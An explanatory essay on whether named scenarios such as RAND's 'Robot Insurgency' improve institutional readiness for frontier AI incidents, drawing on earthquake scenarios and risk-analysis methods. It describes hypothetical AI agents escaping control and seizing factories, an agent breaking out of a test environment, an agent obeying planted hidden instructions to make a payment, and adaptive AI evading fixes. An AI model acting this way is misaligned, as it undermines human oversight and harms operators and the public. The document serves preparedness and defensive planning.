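# Scenario-based preparedness for frontier AI incidents: do named scenarios improve institutional readiness?

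## What scenario-based preparedness is and what readiness means

Scenario-based preparedness means inventing a detailed emergency, working out its consequences, and rehearsing the response before anything like it happens. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI example that the research organisation RAND calls "Robot Insurgency". A cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks come in from around the world. The US President's senior security advisers have to recommend a response without knowing who attacked. A week later they learn that the attack came from AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that nobody controls, and that these agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories.

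Would the two-hour exercise make its participants, or the departments they work for, any better at handling a real AI incident?

Many institutions act as if named scenarios improve readiness. In June 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, brought together more than 50 specialists for the federal government's first AI exercise with industry. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models and the systems built on them, do something similar in private, according to Curi's *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026). A Tom's Hardware summary of her reporting, *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*,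 describes executives imagining a rogue AI that disrupts banks, telecommunications, power or water, and planning how to educate Congress afterwards. This makes "better prepared" ambiguous, because rehearsing a message to Congress makes a company readier to deliver that message but does little to prepare it to shut down an AI agent.

Nobody appears to have run a controlled test of whether a named AI scenario improves the response to a real incident. Any answer has to combine partial evidence from AI exercises, earthquakes and health emergencies, and the AI incidents of 2026.

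### Two families of scenario

Planners use the word "scenario" for two different things, which Rodgers, Sarpy and colleagues (2022) distinguish in *Effectiveness of Past California Earthquake Scenarios in Motivating Mitigation*. An event-and-consequences scenario traces one plausible event through to its effects. For an earthquake, it includes the fault slip, a map of how hard the ground shakes, an engineering estimate of what breaks, and an account of what then happens to people and society. They consider a study that stops at the shaking only a component of a scenario. Robot Insurgency is also an event-and-consequences scenario, though with far less engineering behind it.

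In an alternative-futures exercise, planners write three or four distinct futures instead of focusing on a single event. They then check how a strategy they are considering would fare in each. They look for a strategy with tolerable results in all of them, even if it is the best choice in none.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, gives an example that combines two uncertainties. The first is how soon artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) arrives, with three values: business as usual, about 20 years, and about five years. The second is how hard it is to make such systems safe, with optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic values. Combining them yields nine scenarios, few enough to think through one at a time. Considering the uncertainties together matters because someone who would generally prefer general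 intelligence to come late might prefer it early if safety turned out to be easy. The number of combinations grows quickly as uncertainties are added. One study that Convergence Analysis reviews has 14 uncertainties with 47 values between them, which makes 15,116,544 combinations, and reducing these to four required an expert survey and a computational method.

Incident readiness is mostly a matter of event scenarios. A duty officer deciding whom to phone about an uncontrolled AI agent on a hospital network benefits from having practised a similar event. Scenarios that describe alternative futures are better suited to decisions such as whether a government should build its own AI laboratory, though they also help in choosing which events to practise.

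Scenarios were used in war planning before they were used for earthquakes, but it is unclear how much the earthquake specialists took from the strategists. Rodgers and colleagues trace the use of scenarios in business and strategy to military and defence work in the mid-twentieth century, through Herman Kahn and his colleagues at RAND and the Hudson Institute, and through the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Kahn was best known for his work on how a nuclear war might begin and what would be left afterwards, which in effect follows an event to its consequences. The first US earthquake scenario, a study of San Francisco, was begun in 1967 and published in 1972. California now has more than 30 public earthquake scenarios. Rodgers and colleagues say only that the military work came first, and add that earthquake scenarios have seldom drawn on the futures literature. The origin of RAND's AI exercises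 is clearer, since they adapt RAND's own "Day After" method, which a 2003 RAND book on defence decision-making describes.

Earthquake planners usually set their scenarios in the present or near future, because an earthquake can come any day and because this avoids guessing what the city will look like in ten years. RAND similarly set its AI crises 12 to 18 months ahead, with technology and politics otherwise much as they were. But AI changes far more in that time than a geological fault does. The crisis in Robot Insurgency happens in late 2025 or early 2026, so anyone who reuses it now has to check which of its assumptions still hold.

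### From storyline to exercise

A written scenario becomes a rehearsal when people have to respond to it. The standard US doctrine, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)'s *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), sorts exercises by whether participants discuss a response or carry it out.

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an event and participants take roles and talk through what they would do, in what FEMA calls a no-fault environment. In a functional exercise, the staff who would manage the emergency work through it in real time, using their own plans and chain of command, but they usually only simulate moving people and equipment. In a full-scale exercise, several agencies send real people and equipment and act as though the event had happened. In a drill, one organisation practises one function.

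The three types of exercise differ greatly when the scenario is an escaped AI agent. In a tabletop exercise, the head of security says that she would cut off the agent's network access. In a functional exercise, her team has to spot the alerts, make a decision and reach the regulator. In a full-scale exercise, engineers actually revoke credentials and stop machines, and find out whether the command works. The RAND, CISA and European exercises were all tabletops, so participants only had to say that they would shut something down.

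Organisers keep an exercise moving with injects, new pieces of information that force a decision. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* explains that the situation in a basic tabletop stays as the facilitator first described it, while in a more advanced one it changes through pre-scripted messages, such as a note, a simulated phone call or a video. The news that AI agents were behind the Los Angeles attack is one such inject. Injects can also be mundane. A consultant interviewed in Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* sometimes announces that the chief information officer is stuck in an elevator. For larger exercises, planners keep a master list of who sends each inject, who receives it, when, and what the recipient is expected to do. They may keep spare injects for players who don't respond as expected. This planning makes an exercise manageable and repeatable, but it also means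 that the threat mostly follows the planners' script, which is a better fit for an earthquake than for an opponent.

After an exercise, evaluators write an after-action report, which compares what people did with the exercise's objectives. FEMA pairs it with an improvement plan, a list of corrective actions that the organisation tracks until they are done. RAND's report on Robot Insurgency is also called an after-action report, but it collects what players in four runs said they lacked. RAND has no power to assign corrective actions, so acting on the findings is up to government.

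### What counts as an AI incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) defines an AI incident as an event that resulted in real-world harm, or that could have but did not (a near miss). Wei and Heim offer this as a working definition and note that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025.

The newest official definition is based on control. On 16 October 2026 the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies define an "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence, their term) as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits on its task or human oversight of it. The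 AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

The two definitions sort cases differently:

- Fraudsters use AI to steal $25.6 million, a case that Wei and Heim list. This is an incident by its effects. It is no control incident, because the AI did as people told it.
- An agent breaks out of its test environment and damages nothing. The agencies would count a significant breakout at once. Wei and Heim would count it if harm could have followed.
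- An attacker plants hidden instructions that an agent reads and obeys, and the agent makes an unauthorised payment. The agencies treat this as an instructed action, so the control incident disappears. The money does too.

Even the meaning of "near miss" varies. The agencies use it to mean a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, which may come a step earlier than a near miss of harm.

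For preparedness, it is safer to define an AI incident broadly, as an event in which an AI system causes harm, people use one to cause harm, or either nearly happens. In the first hours, responders may not know whether a criminal, a state or the agent itself is responsible, which is the whole difficulty in the first half of Robot Insurgency. An institution that had practised only for control incidents would first have to debate whether it was facing one.

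How an incident is defined also determines who must report it and to whom. As of November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions with reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. The duties they describe have different triggers. Chinese rules cover illegal content, EU rules cover "serious incidents", and California's rules cover certain safety and security incidents at frontier developers. A team could successfully contain an agent and still miss a legal duty to report the incident.

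### Four meanings of readiness

When somebody claims that an exercise improved readiness, they could mean that the participants feel more confident, or that the organisation now has a written plan and the right phone numbers. They could also mean that the organisation has the authority, staff and equipment to carry out the plan, or that it does better in a real event by noticing the problem sooner, deciding faster, telling the right people, containing the damage and recovering.

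A questionnaire is enough to measure confidence, and an auditor can quickly check for plans and contacts. Authority and resources are harder to assess. Smith and colleagues report that participants in the RAND exercises wanted to shut down compromised machines but thought the US government was poorly able to do so, because it would need the cooperation of the companies that build and run them, some of which are abroad. An adviser can recommend a shutdown even if no one in the room has both the legal authority and the technical means to carry it out.

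An exercise can raise a team's confidence without improving its performance. Suppose an AI company rehearses the escape of an agent. The team agrees within ten minutes to revoke the agent's credentials, and everyone sincerely rates the session nine out of ten. Four months later, on a Sunday, an agent does escape. The engineer on call lacks permission to revoke credentials and the manager who has it is on a plane, so the exercise doesn't help the team respond.

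Researchers who study scenarios also have to separate people's opinions of them from their effects. Rodgers and colleagues asked users and developers of California's earthquake scenarios how likely they were, on a scale from 1 to 10, to recommend that decision-makers use them. They then subtracted the percentage who answered 6 or less from the percentage who answered 9 or 10, a market research measure called the Net Promoter Score. The score was high, but 26 of the 63 interviewees had helped develop scenarios, and the score doesn't measure whether any buildings were strengthened. To learn about effects, the researchers kept a separate log of safety measures that interviewees connected with scenarios, and checked it against ordinances and government reports where they could. The log covers only work done before an earthquake, not the emergency response.

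Confidence can also fall for good reasons. Many of RAND's participants said that existing capabilities would not be enough, and if they were right, the two-hour exercise was worthwhile. In contrast, Brian Donohue, a security researcher, described to Hurley teams with no clear aim who end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons".

Institutional readiness should mean a demonstrated ability to detect, decide, notify, contain and recover, with the authority and resources to do so. Confidence does not count as readiness, and plans and contacts count only to the extent that people can use them.

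### The chain from scenario to response

For a rehearsed scenario to make a real response better by the route its advocates usually have in mind, all of the following have to hold:

1. The scenario is useful. It contains decisions that responders will really face, which takes some estimate of the hazard, of whom and what it reaches, and of how badly they would suffer.
2. The choice of scenarios is suitable. Practising them builds abilities that the institution will also need in incidents nobody scripted.
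3. The rehearsal is realistic enough for weaknesses to show, with the right people, incomplete information and real limits on what they may do.
4. Somebody with a budget and a deadline acts on the findings.
5. The changes still hold when an incident comes, and the institution performs better than it would have without them.

Each of these five steps can seem plausible, which makes it easy to overestimate the chance that all of them hold. If each held with probability 0.8, independently of the others, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The numbers are illustrative, and the steps are surely not independent, since an organisation that takes its exercises seriously probably also follows up on them. Still, good evidence that one step holds is only weak evidence that the last one does.

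Scenario exercises can also improve readiness without the fourth step, because people who have rehearsed together know whom to call and how the other side thinks. Interviewees told Rodgers and colleagues that developing a scenario broadens perspectives and fosters collaboration. These benefits don't depend on an improvement plan, but institutions lose them when people change jobs.

### What a name might add

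A named scenario is a specific invented event with a title and a fixed storyline that several institutions can plan and rehearse against. The steps above don't require a title, but one might plausibly help. A regulator, a company and a ministry can refer to "Robot Insurgency" in an email without describing it again. A title may also help people remember the scenario in the years between exercises and draw public attention, which is useful to those seeking money to fix problems found in the exercise.

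Much of this, though, may come from the fixed storyline rather than the name. RAND could compare four groups because they all faced nearly the same event, and it could have done so if the event had been called "Scenario 7". People interviewed by Rodgers and colleagues said earthquake scenarios are effective because of collaborative development, scientific credibility, plausibility, practical results, specific recommendations and clear communication. That list doesn't include a memorable name, unless it counts as part of clear communication.

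Names can mislead as well. "Robot Insurgency" suggests marching machines, but RAND explains in a footnote that the AI also takes over the control systems of water and power supplies. Readers may focus on the image and overlook the technical details. Tom's Hardware, for example, likened the companies' planning to the disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*. A fair test of the name would present the same storyline under different titles and compare how institutions prepared. Nobody seems to have tried this.

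## How a scenario combines hazard, exposure and vulnerability

A strong earthquake in an empty desert harms nobody. The same earthquake under a city may kill thousands of people, or very few if the buildings are sound. Disaster specialists therefore distinguish hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the event or actor that can cause harm. Exposure is the people, systems and assets it can reach. Vulnerability is how badly those people and systems suffer once it reaches them, given their weaknesses and ability to cope.

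PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk*, a United Nations guide, gives the usual formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

If any of the three is zero, there is no risk, so a planner can work on whichever is easiest to change. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) apply the formula to AI and explain it with a chemical plant. The owners can use less dangerous chemicals (a smaller hazard), build the plant far from towns (less exposure) or give the workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). They add that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", since chemicals and towns are not numbers that can be multiplied. To calculate a number, a planner needs measurable quantities, such as how many people live within five kilometres and what share of them a leak would injure.

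According to Bekaert, Fonton and colleagues (2025), climate scientists adopted this three-part definition in 2012–2014, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change moved away from an approach centred on vulnerability. Separating exposure from vulnerability is useful because they have different remedies. An old hospital computer with no network connection is vulnerable but barely exposed to remote attacks, so replacing it would do little to reduce the risk from them.

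Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a version of the formula that divides by the ability to cope, and point out that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a powerful AI system. The formula then gives an infinite risk, which is better read as a warning than as a calculation. Dividing by the ability to cope also counts it twice if vulnerability already includes it, as it does in the climate panel's definition.

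A more practical variant comes from the WorldRiskIndex, which ranks 193 countries in the annual WorldRiskReport. It has three components of vulnerability:

- Susceptibility is the structural weakness that makes damage likely. At a water company, this might be pumps and office computers on the same network.
- Coping capacity is what people can do during and just after the event, such as running the pumps by hand tonight.
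- Adaptive capacity is the ability to make long-term changes, such as a five-year programme to replace old controllers.

An exercise can test in an afternoon how well a company copes. It can also show that the network is badly designed, but it will take years to see whether the company adapts. The index combines exposure and vulnerability as a geometric mean, the square root of their product, and counts the hazard as part of exposure. The highest score is about 46 out of 100, and the publishers warn that scores are not probabilities of disaster.

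### Consequences without a probability

The full risk from earthquakes, or from AI, covers every event that could happen. In a simple form, it is a sum:

expected yearly loss = Σ (yearly frequency of event *i* × loss if event *i* happens)

A scenario describes one event and the loss it would cause, but not how often such an event occurs. PreventionWeb calls this a deterministic assessment, as opposed to a probabilistic one, which covers the likelihood of all possible events.

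A scenario can describe an event's consequences without giving its probability, which limits its uses. Suppose that strengthening a city's bridges costs $1 billion and would save $10 billion in one imagined earthquake. If the work helps in no other event, it pays for itself only if that earthquake has more than a 10% chance of happening during the bridges' lifetime. The scenario alone therefore can't show whether the work is worth the cost. *The ShakeOut Scenario* (Jones, Bernknopf and colleagues, 2008) accordingly lists evaluating the cost-effectiveness of safety measures among its inappropriate uses, along with changing building codes and deciding where to live. Its recommended uses include training emergency responders, urban planning and finding weaknesses in infrastructure.

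Probability was one reason for setting the earthquake scenario on the southern San Andreas Fault, out of more than 300 faults in Southern California that can produce damaging earthquakes. The southern San Andreas has produced earthquakes of about this size every 150 years on average, and part of it last ruptured more than 300 years ago. Nobody has a comparable record for uncontrolled AI agents, so there is much less evidence for claiming that the event in an AI scenario is likely enough to be worth rehearsing.

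### Building the ShakeOut earthquake

In 2008 the US Geological Survey and the California Geological Survey published the ShakeOut earthquake scenario, which had more than 300 contributors, as the basis for an emergency exercise that November. The imaginary earthquake strikes at 10 a.m. on 13 November 2008.

Earth scientists began with the hazard, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake that ruptures the southernmost 300 km of the San Andreas Fault. They assumed that each stretch of the fault would release the slip built up since its last earthquake, between 2 and 7 metres, and added some random variation. Four teams then modelled the shaking independently. Their results shared several features, including 45 to 60 seconds of very strong shaking in parts of East Los Angeles and the San Gabriel Valley.

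Engineers then counted the infrastructure that runs across the fault, including 966 road crossings, 141 power transmission lines, 90 fibre-optic cables and 32 aqueducts, many of them crowded into a few mountain passes. To estimate building losses, they used HAZUS, a FEMA program that combines the shaking with a database of structures and their likely weaknesses. They improved the database with tax records in Los Angeles County, but other counties had only default data.

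A program like HAZUS contains little information about how long a particular water company needs to repair its pipes. The team therefore commissioned 13 special studies and held six expert panels, mostly with the people who run utilities. Before estimating damage and repair times, the experts saw the shaking maps and the damage that others had estimated for connected services. Water engineers, for instance, could account for damaged roads or power lines. The scenario therefore includes some of the dependencies between services.

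Those dependencies account for much of the harm. Brittle water pipes break in so many places that the worst-hit areas may have no tap water for six months. About 1,600 fires start, and 1,200 of them are too large for one fire engine company to handle, while hydrants lose pressure and traffic blocks the roads. Fire causes about half of the scenario's 1,800 deaths. Another 50,000 people need emergency room care. Businesses with undamaged buildings also close because they have no water, which costs about $50 billion.

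| Loss in the 2008 report | Billions of 2008 dollars |
|---|---|
| Fire damage to buildings and contents | 65.0 |
| Other damage to buildings and contents | 46.2 |
| Damage to highways and pipelines | 1.5 |
| Business interruption | 96.2 |
| Relocation and traffic delays | 4.4 |
| Total | 213.3 |

The decimal places suggest more precision than the method supports. The team used its lowest estimate of fire damage because the spread of fire depends on unpredictable factors. Structural engineers judged the collapse of some older steel high-rises credible, but nobody could say how many would fall without studying each building, so the team assumed five for the drill. *The ShakeOut scenario* (2011), a later version of the study, lowers the total to $191 billion and the business losses from water outages to $24 billion, about half the earlier figure, but hardly changes the sequence of events. The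 finding useful to a fire chief, that the water will probably fail when the fires start, is more robust than the dollar figures.

### The same terms for AI

In an AI incident, the hazard has three parts. Capability is what the system can do, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. Access is the tools, passwords and network connections that let it act. The third part is intent, if a person directs the attack, or propensity, if the AI system itself tends to take harmful actions that nobody asked for. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "threat" for a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability. A capable model with no access to anything important is a small hazard, but it may become a large one if somebody gives it an administrator's password.

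Exposure covers the systems that the AI can reach and the people who depend on them. A clinic that uses no AI is exposed if its water company uses it. Access and exposure overlap because the connection that gives an agent access to a pump also exposes the pump to the agent, so a planner should count that connection once.

Vulnerability includes slow decisions as well as unpatched software and missing manual fallbacks. If the number of machines an agent controls doubles every 30 minutes, it grows 16-fold during a two-hour wait for permission to disconnect the agent. In Robot Insurgency, the RAND exercise about AI agents that nobody controls, the agents are the hazard, and vehicles, utilities and factories are exposed. Much of the vulnerability is the government's poor ability to shut machines down.

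Hendrycks and Mazeika sort AI safety research in the same way. Making models robust to attack reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure to hazards, and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) reduces the hazard. Work on the wider system, such as improving institutions, can reduce all three. They wrote for researchers deciding what to study, so their scheme is more useful for choosing defences than for writing a storyline.

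Liu, Lauta and Maas argue in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024, first published in 2018) that people who study human extinction concentrate too much on hazards. They write that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die", and they sort vulnerabilities partly by how they arise. Some come from omission, as when nobody has built a defence, and some from negligence, as when the whole world relies on computer chips with the same security flaw. Others are deliberate, as when an intelligence agency keeps quiet about a flaw in infrastructure software because it may want to use it. This classification works just as well for a regional power cut. It also helps to identify who should take part in an exercise, such as someone with the budget to fix an omission or someone who can overrule an agency that is keeping a flaw secret.

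Not all AI researchers use the terms this way. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C²AIRA)* (2023) uses "vulnerability" to mean the characteristics that make the AI system itself susceptible to harm. Both usages make sense, depending on what one wants to protect. An AI agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email is a vulnerable asset for the company that runs it and a hazard to the bank whose accounts it can reach. When rehearsing a public emergency, it is usually better to start with the bank and its customers.

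### A worked example with water utilities

Suppose a country has 1,000 water utilities. Of these, 400 run a remote-control product that an outsider can reach over the internet. An AI-enabled attack reaches 30% of the 400, or 120 utilities. A quarter of those 120 have neither a software patch nor a way to run their pumps by hand, so the attack disrupts 30 utilities:

1,000 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 30

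All these numbers are invented. The 40% is exposure and the 25% is vulnerability. The 30% depends on both the attacker and how well the network keeps attackers out.

Halving any one factor reduces the result to 15. The vendor could take half the installations off the internet, network operators could block half the attacks, or half the unprotected utilities could train their staff to work the pumps by hand. These measures have the same effect in the calculation, but manual operation would also help in a flood or a software failure, which is a reason to prefer it if the costs are similar.

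The 25% figure assumes that the two weaknesses are unrelated. If half of the 120 utilities lack a patch and half lack a manual fallback, a quarter then lack both, which gives the 30 disrupted utilities. But small, poor utilities may well lack both. If the same half lacks both, the attack disrupts 60. A planner who knows only the two averages can't tell these cases apart.

Now suppose all 400 utilities get their updates from the vendor's one server. There is a 30% chance that the attacker takes over this server and reaches every utility, and a 70% chance that the attack fails and reaches none. A quarter of the 400 are still unprotected, so the attack disrupts either 100 utilities or none. The average is still 0.3 × 100 = 30.

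The shared server affects whether the government has enough emergency crews. Suppose it has 50, and each can help one utility. If the attack succeeded or failed at each utility independently, the number disrupted would nearly always be between 20 and 40, so 50 crews would be enough. With the shared server, there is a 70% chance that no crews will be needed and a 30% chance that the government will be 50 crews short.

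The shortage also increases the average harm. Suppose a utility is out of service for two days if a crew comes and ten days if none does. When the attacks are independent, 30 utilities lose about 60 days of service in total. When the attacks share a cause, the bad case leads to 50 × 2 + 50 × 10 = 600 lost days of service. This happens 30% of the time, so the average is 180 days, three times as much, although the average number of disrupted utilities is the same.

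Measures that looked equivalent now also have different effects. Halving the chance that the attacker takes over the server makes the bad case rarer, but it still affects 100 utilities. Halving the share of unprotected utilities cuts that number to 50, which the crews can handle, although the bad case remains just as likely. Exercise planners should therefore ask what the 400 utilities have in common before they rehearse an incident of average size.

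Jones and colleagues describe a similar effect with earthquakes. After the Northridge earthquake of 1994, Los Angeles could get help from neighbouring communities. In the ShakeOut scenario, the earthquake is much larger, so the neighbours need help themselves, and aid has to come more slowly from Arizona, Nevada and northern California. The ability to cope falls as the number of victims rises, so it is a mistake to assume that the ability measured in small emergencies will hold in a large one.

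### When one failure causes another

A common cause affects many places at once. In a cascade, one failure causes the next, so a system that has been harmed becomes a hazard to others. For example, if an attack stops a water utility from pumping, the loss of water is a hazard to a hospital or a fire brigade.

*Overview of the HayWired Scenario Societal-Consequences Volume* (Wein, 2021) describes the effects of a hypothetical magnitude 7.0 earthquake near Oakland. Earthquake damage and power cuts weaken the telephone network just as everybody tries to call. Permanent backup power lasts from hours to a few days, after which trucks have to bring fuel. Broken water pipes hamper the fight against about 400 large fires. Property damage causes most of the business losses, and water, power and telephone outages amplify them. Over six months the state's economy loses $44.2 billion in output, but Wein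 reports that businesses could avoid 42% of this by holding stocks, moving their work elsewhere and catching up on orders later. An estimate that only added up damaged buildings would leave out both the amplification and businesses' capacity to cope.

Repairs can depend on each other too. In the ShakeOut scenario, crews can't mend the pipelines at Cajon Pass until the motorway reopens, and a wildfire that starts at the damaged power lines may delay the reopening. If each company assumes the others are working normally when it estimates its repair time, every estimate will be too short.

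Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects AI agents to make such chains more common. He relies on *Normal Accidents*, in which Charles Perrow argues that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseeable ways and which leave little slack in time or capacity to correct mistakes. People are now adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to infrastructure that already fits this description, so Jackson thinks we should assume a future of "normal AI accidents". This argument by analogy provides no estimate of how often such accidents will happen or how large they will be, but it gives planners a good reason to follow an AI incident beyond the first system that fails.

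### Finding scenarios systematically

ShakeOut's planners could draw on decades of earthquake research, whereas AI companies mostly depend on people to think of possible hazards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. He proposes Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers already use in aviation, rail and the car industry.

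STPA starts from the losses that people want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. (It calls these conditions "hazards", a different use of the word from the one above.) Analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what feedback each controller receives. For every command in the diagram, they ask how it could become unsafe. Finally they work out why that might happen. Take a water utility where an engineer can disconnect an AI agent from the pumps:

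- She doesn't disconnect it, because the alarm goes to a mailbox that nobody reads.
- She disconnects it when that is dangerous, because the agent is the only thing regulating the pressure.
- She disconnects it too late, because she first has to reach her manager.
- She leaves it disconnected for too short a time and reconnects it while its stolen passwords still work.

Each of these could be used directly as an inject in an exercise. The method is also good at finding accidents in which every part works as designed, because it looks at the connections between parts. Hendrycks and Mazeika make the related criticism that analyses tracing a failure to one "root cause" leave out feedback loops and diffuse influences, such as pressure to release a product quickly.

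The most concrete evidence Mylius cites that the method is useful comes from Google, where two engineers applied STPA part-time for five months. They found defects and judged that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is an impressive result for a small effort, but they made the judgement in hindsight, and it concerns the reliability of online services.

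STPA does not estimate how likely each scenario is, so it can produce a long list with no obvious place to start. Mylius's demonstration, on an AI agent doing research inside an AI company, begins with 18 hazards and follows only one. The results also depend on the diagram. If the diagram omits the update server that 400 utilities share, the analysts may never find it by asking about each utility's own commands.

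In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts map the sequences of events that could end in disaster and estimate the probability and severity of each. Nuclear engineers, for example, calculate how likely different sequences are to damage a reactor core, and so learn which safeguards matter most. In a diagram of the water utility scenario, the first branch would be whether the attacker takes over the vendor's server. This branch separates the two possible outcomes, 100 disrupted utilities or none, which an average would hide. The method can therefore account for common causes, but only if analysts think to include them.

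*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the method for general-purpose AI. Assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings let it do, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. Because there is little historical data, they place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their assumptions.

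Broad ranges represent experts' uncertainty accurately, but that uncertainty grows when assessors multiply the ranges. Suppose experts can say only that the attack will reach 3% to 30% of the 400 utilities, and that 5% to 50% of those reached will be unprotected. The number disrupted could then be anywhere from 0.6 to 60. That range is too wide to determine how many crews to hire, but it may be enough to justify an exercise.

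Simple scores hide this uncertainty. In a risk matrix that PreventionWeb describes, assessors multiply a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5. A very unlikely catastrophe and a very likely nuisance both score 5, yet they need different preparations. An AI provider's framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds a third factor, how hard a hazard is to observe, and gives scores from 1 to 64. The extra factor is sensible, since nobody can respond to an incident they haven't noticed, but a planner still can't tell from the score what would happen or to whom.

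Wisakanto and colleagues see a deeper difficulty in applying the traditional method to AI. Engineers can estimate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and circuit breakers. A modern AI model has no comparable parts with known failure rates. It may also fail in ways nobody has identified, and its behaviour can change with each new release. They compare the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Unlike a grid component, an AI agent might also respond to a fix by looking for another way to cause a failure, as a human attacker would.

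## What changes when the hazard is an adversary or an adaptive AI system

An adaptive hazard is one that observes defences and changes its behaviour in response. Strengthening the water pipes in Los Angeles will not shift the next San Andreas earthquake to a city with weaker pipes, but a burglar who sees a new lock on one house may well try the house next door. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, draw a similar contrast between natural or engineering hazards and terrorists or hostile states, who can observe a country's vulnerabilities and adapt their plans.

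The formula risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability still applies to an adversary or an adaptive AI system, but planners can no longer estimate the factors separately, because strengthening a site makes it less vulnerable and also changes how likely an attack is, both there and elsewhere. In the example of the 400 water utilities with the shared remote-control product, 100 are unprotected. An attacker with time to attack only 30 utilities disrupts 7.5 on average if he picks them blindly, but 30 if he can tell which are unprotected. If the government trains half of the 100 to run their pumps by hand, the blind attacker's average halves, but the informed attacker still disrupts 30, because the 50 remaining easy targets are more than he has time to attack.

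### Two targets and one defence budget

Suppose target A is worth 100 and target B is worth 60, in the planner's unit of loss. An attack on an undefended target succeeds half the time, and full defence cuts this to 10%. The planner can defend one target fully or divide the same budget between the two. Each tenth of the budget spent on a target lowers the chance that an attack on it succeeds by four percentage points. There will be one attack.

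From past attacks, the planner expects the attacker to choose A 80% of the time. If she defends A fully, the expected loss is

0.8 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 8 + 6 = 14

Defending B instead would give an expected loss of 41.2, so the planner defends A. But an attacker who sees the defences can expect to do 10 units of damage at A and 30 at B, so he attacks B. The expected loss is then 30, more than twice the forecast. The 80% may have accurately described the attacker's past behaviour, but it stopped being accurate once the planner acted on it.

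She can do better by assuming that the attacker will see the defences. If she spends a share *x* of the budget on A, the expected losses are:

- attack on A: 100 × (0.5 − 0.4*x*) = 50 − 40*x*
- attack on B: 60 × (0.5 − 0.4(1 − *x*)) = 6 + 24*x*

The attacker will choose the target with the larger expected loss, so the planner should make the two losses equal, which happens at *x* = 0.6875. About 69% of the budget then goes to A and 31% to B, and the expected loss is 22.5 whichever target the attacker chooses. Any other split leaves one target with an expected loss above 22.5.

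With the equal split, the planner doesn't have to forecast the attacker's choice or understand his motives, because the loss is the same at both targets. But if the attacker never looks at the defences and her 80% forecast is right, she loses 22.5 instead of the 14 she would lose by defending only A. If *q* is the chance that he sees the defences and responds, defending only A loses 14 + 16*q* on average, so the split is better when *q* is above 53%. Much of the disagreement among specialists in terrorism risk is in effect about *q*.

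### The dispute over threat × vulnerability × consequence

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted probabilistic risk assessment from nuclear engineering. A common version defines risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the damage from a successful attack.

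Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that methods built on this formula can fail to direct money to where it reduces risk most. The US National Academies later cited him in a review of the Department of Homeland Security's risk analysis, which warned that pitfalls in such tools can sometimes invalidate the results. One of his objections is that the formula leaves out correlations between its factors, and that these can reverse a ranking of risks. Brown and Cox (2011) restate this objection in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*.

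For example, suppose a guard leaves a depot's gate open on half of all days, and a thief comes on half of all days. An assessor who measures these rates separately and multiplies them gets a 25% chance of theft on any day. But if the thief watches the gate and comes only when it is open, the chance is 50%. At a second depot, the gate is open on 60% of days and a thief comes on 60% of days without looking first, so the chance of theft is 36%. The assessor would wrongly rank the second depot as the greater risk. The formula is correct if vulnerability means the chance of success on the days when an attacker comes, but checking the gate on random days doesn't measure that.

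Estimating the likelihood of an attack can also change that likelihood, as Brown and Cox (2011) show in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail. He carries out the middle one, so the two ranked highest never happen. An attacker who doesn't know what will work instead trusts the experts and tries whatever they rank as most likely to succeed. A random ranking would have predicted his attack just as well, because he would have followed that too.

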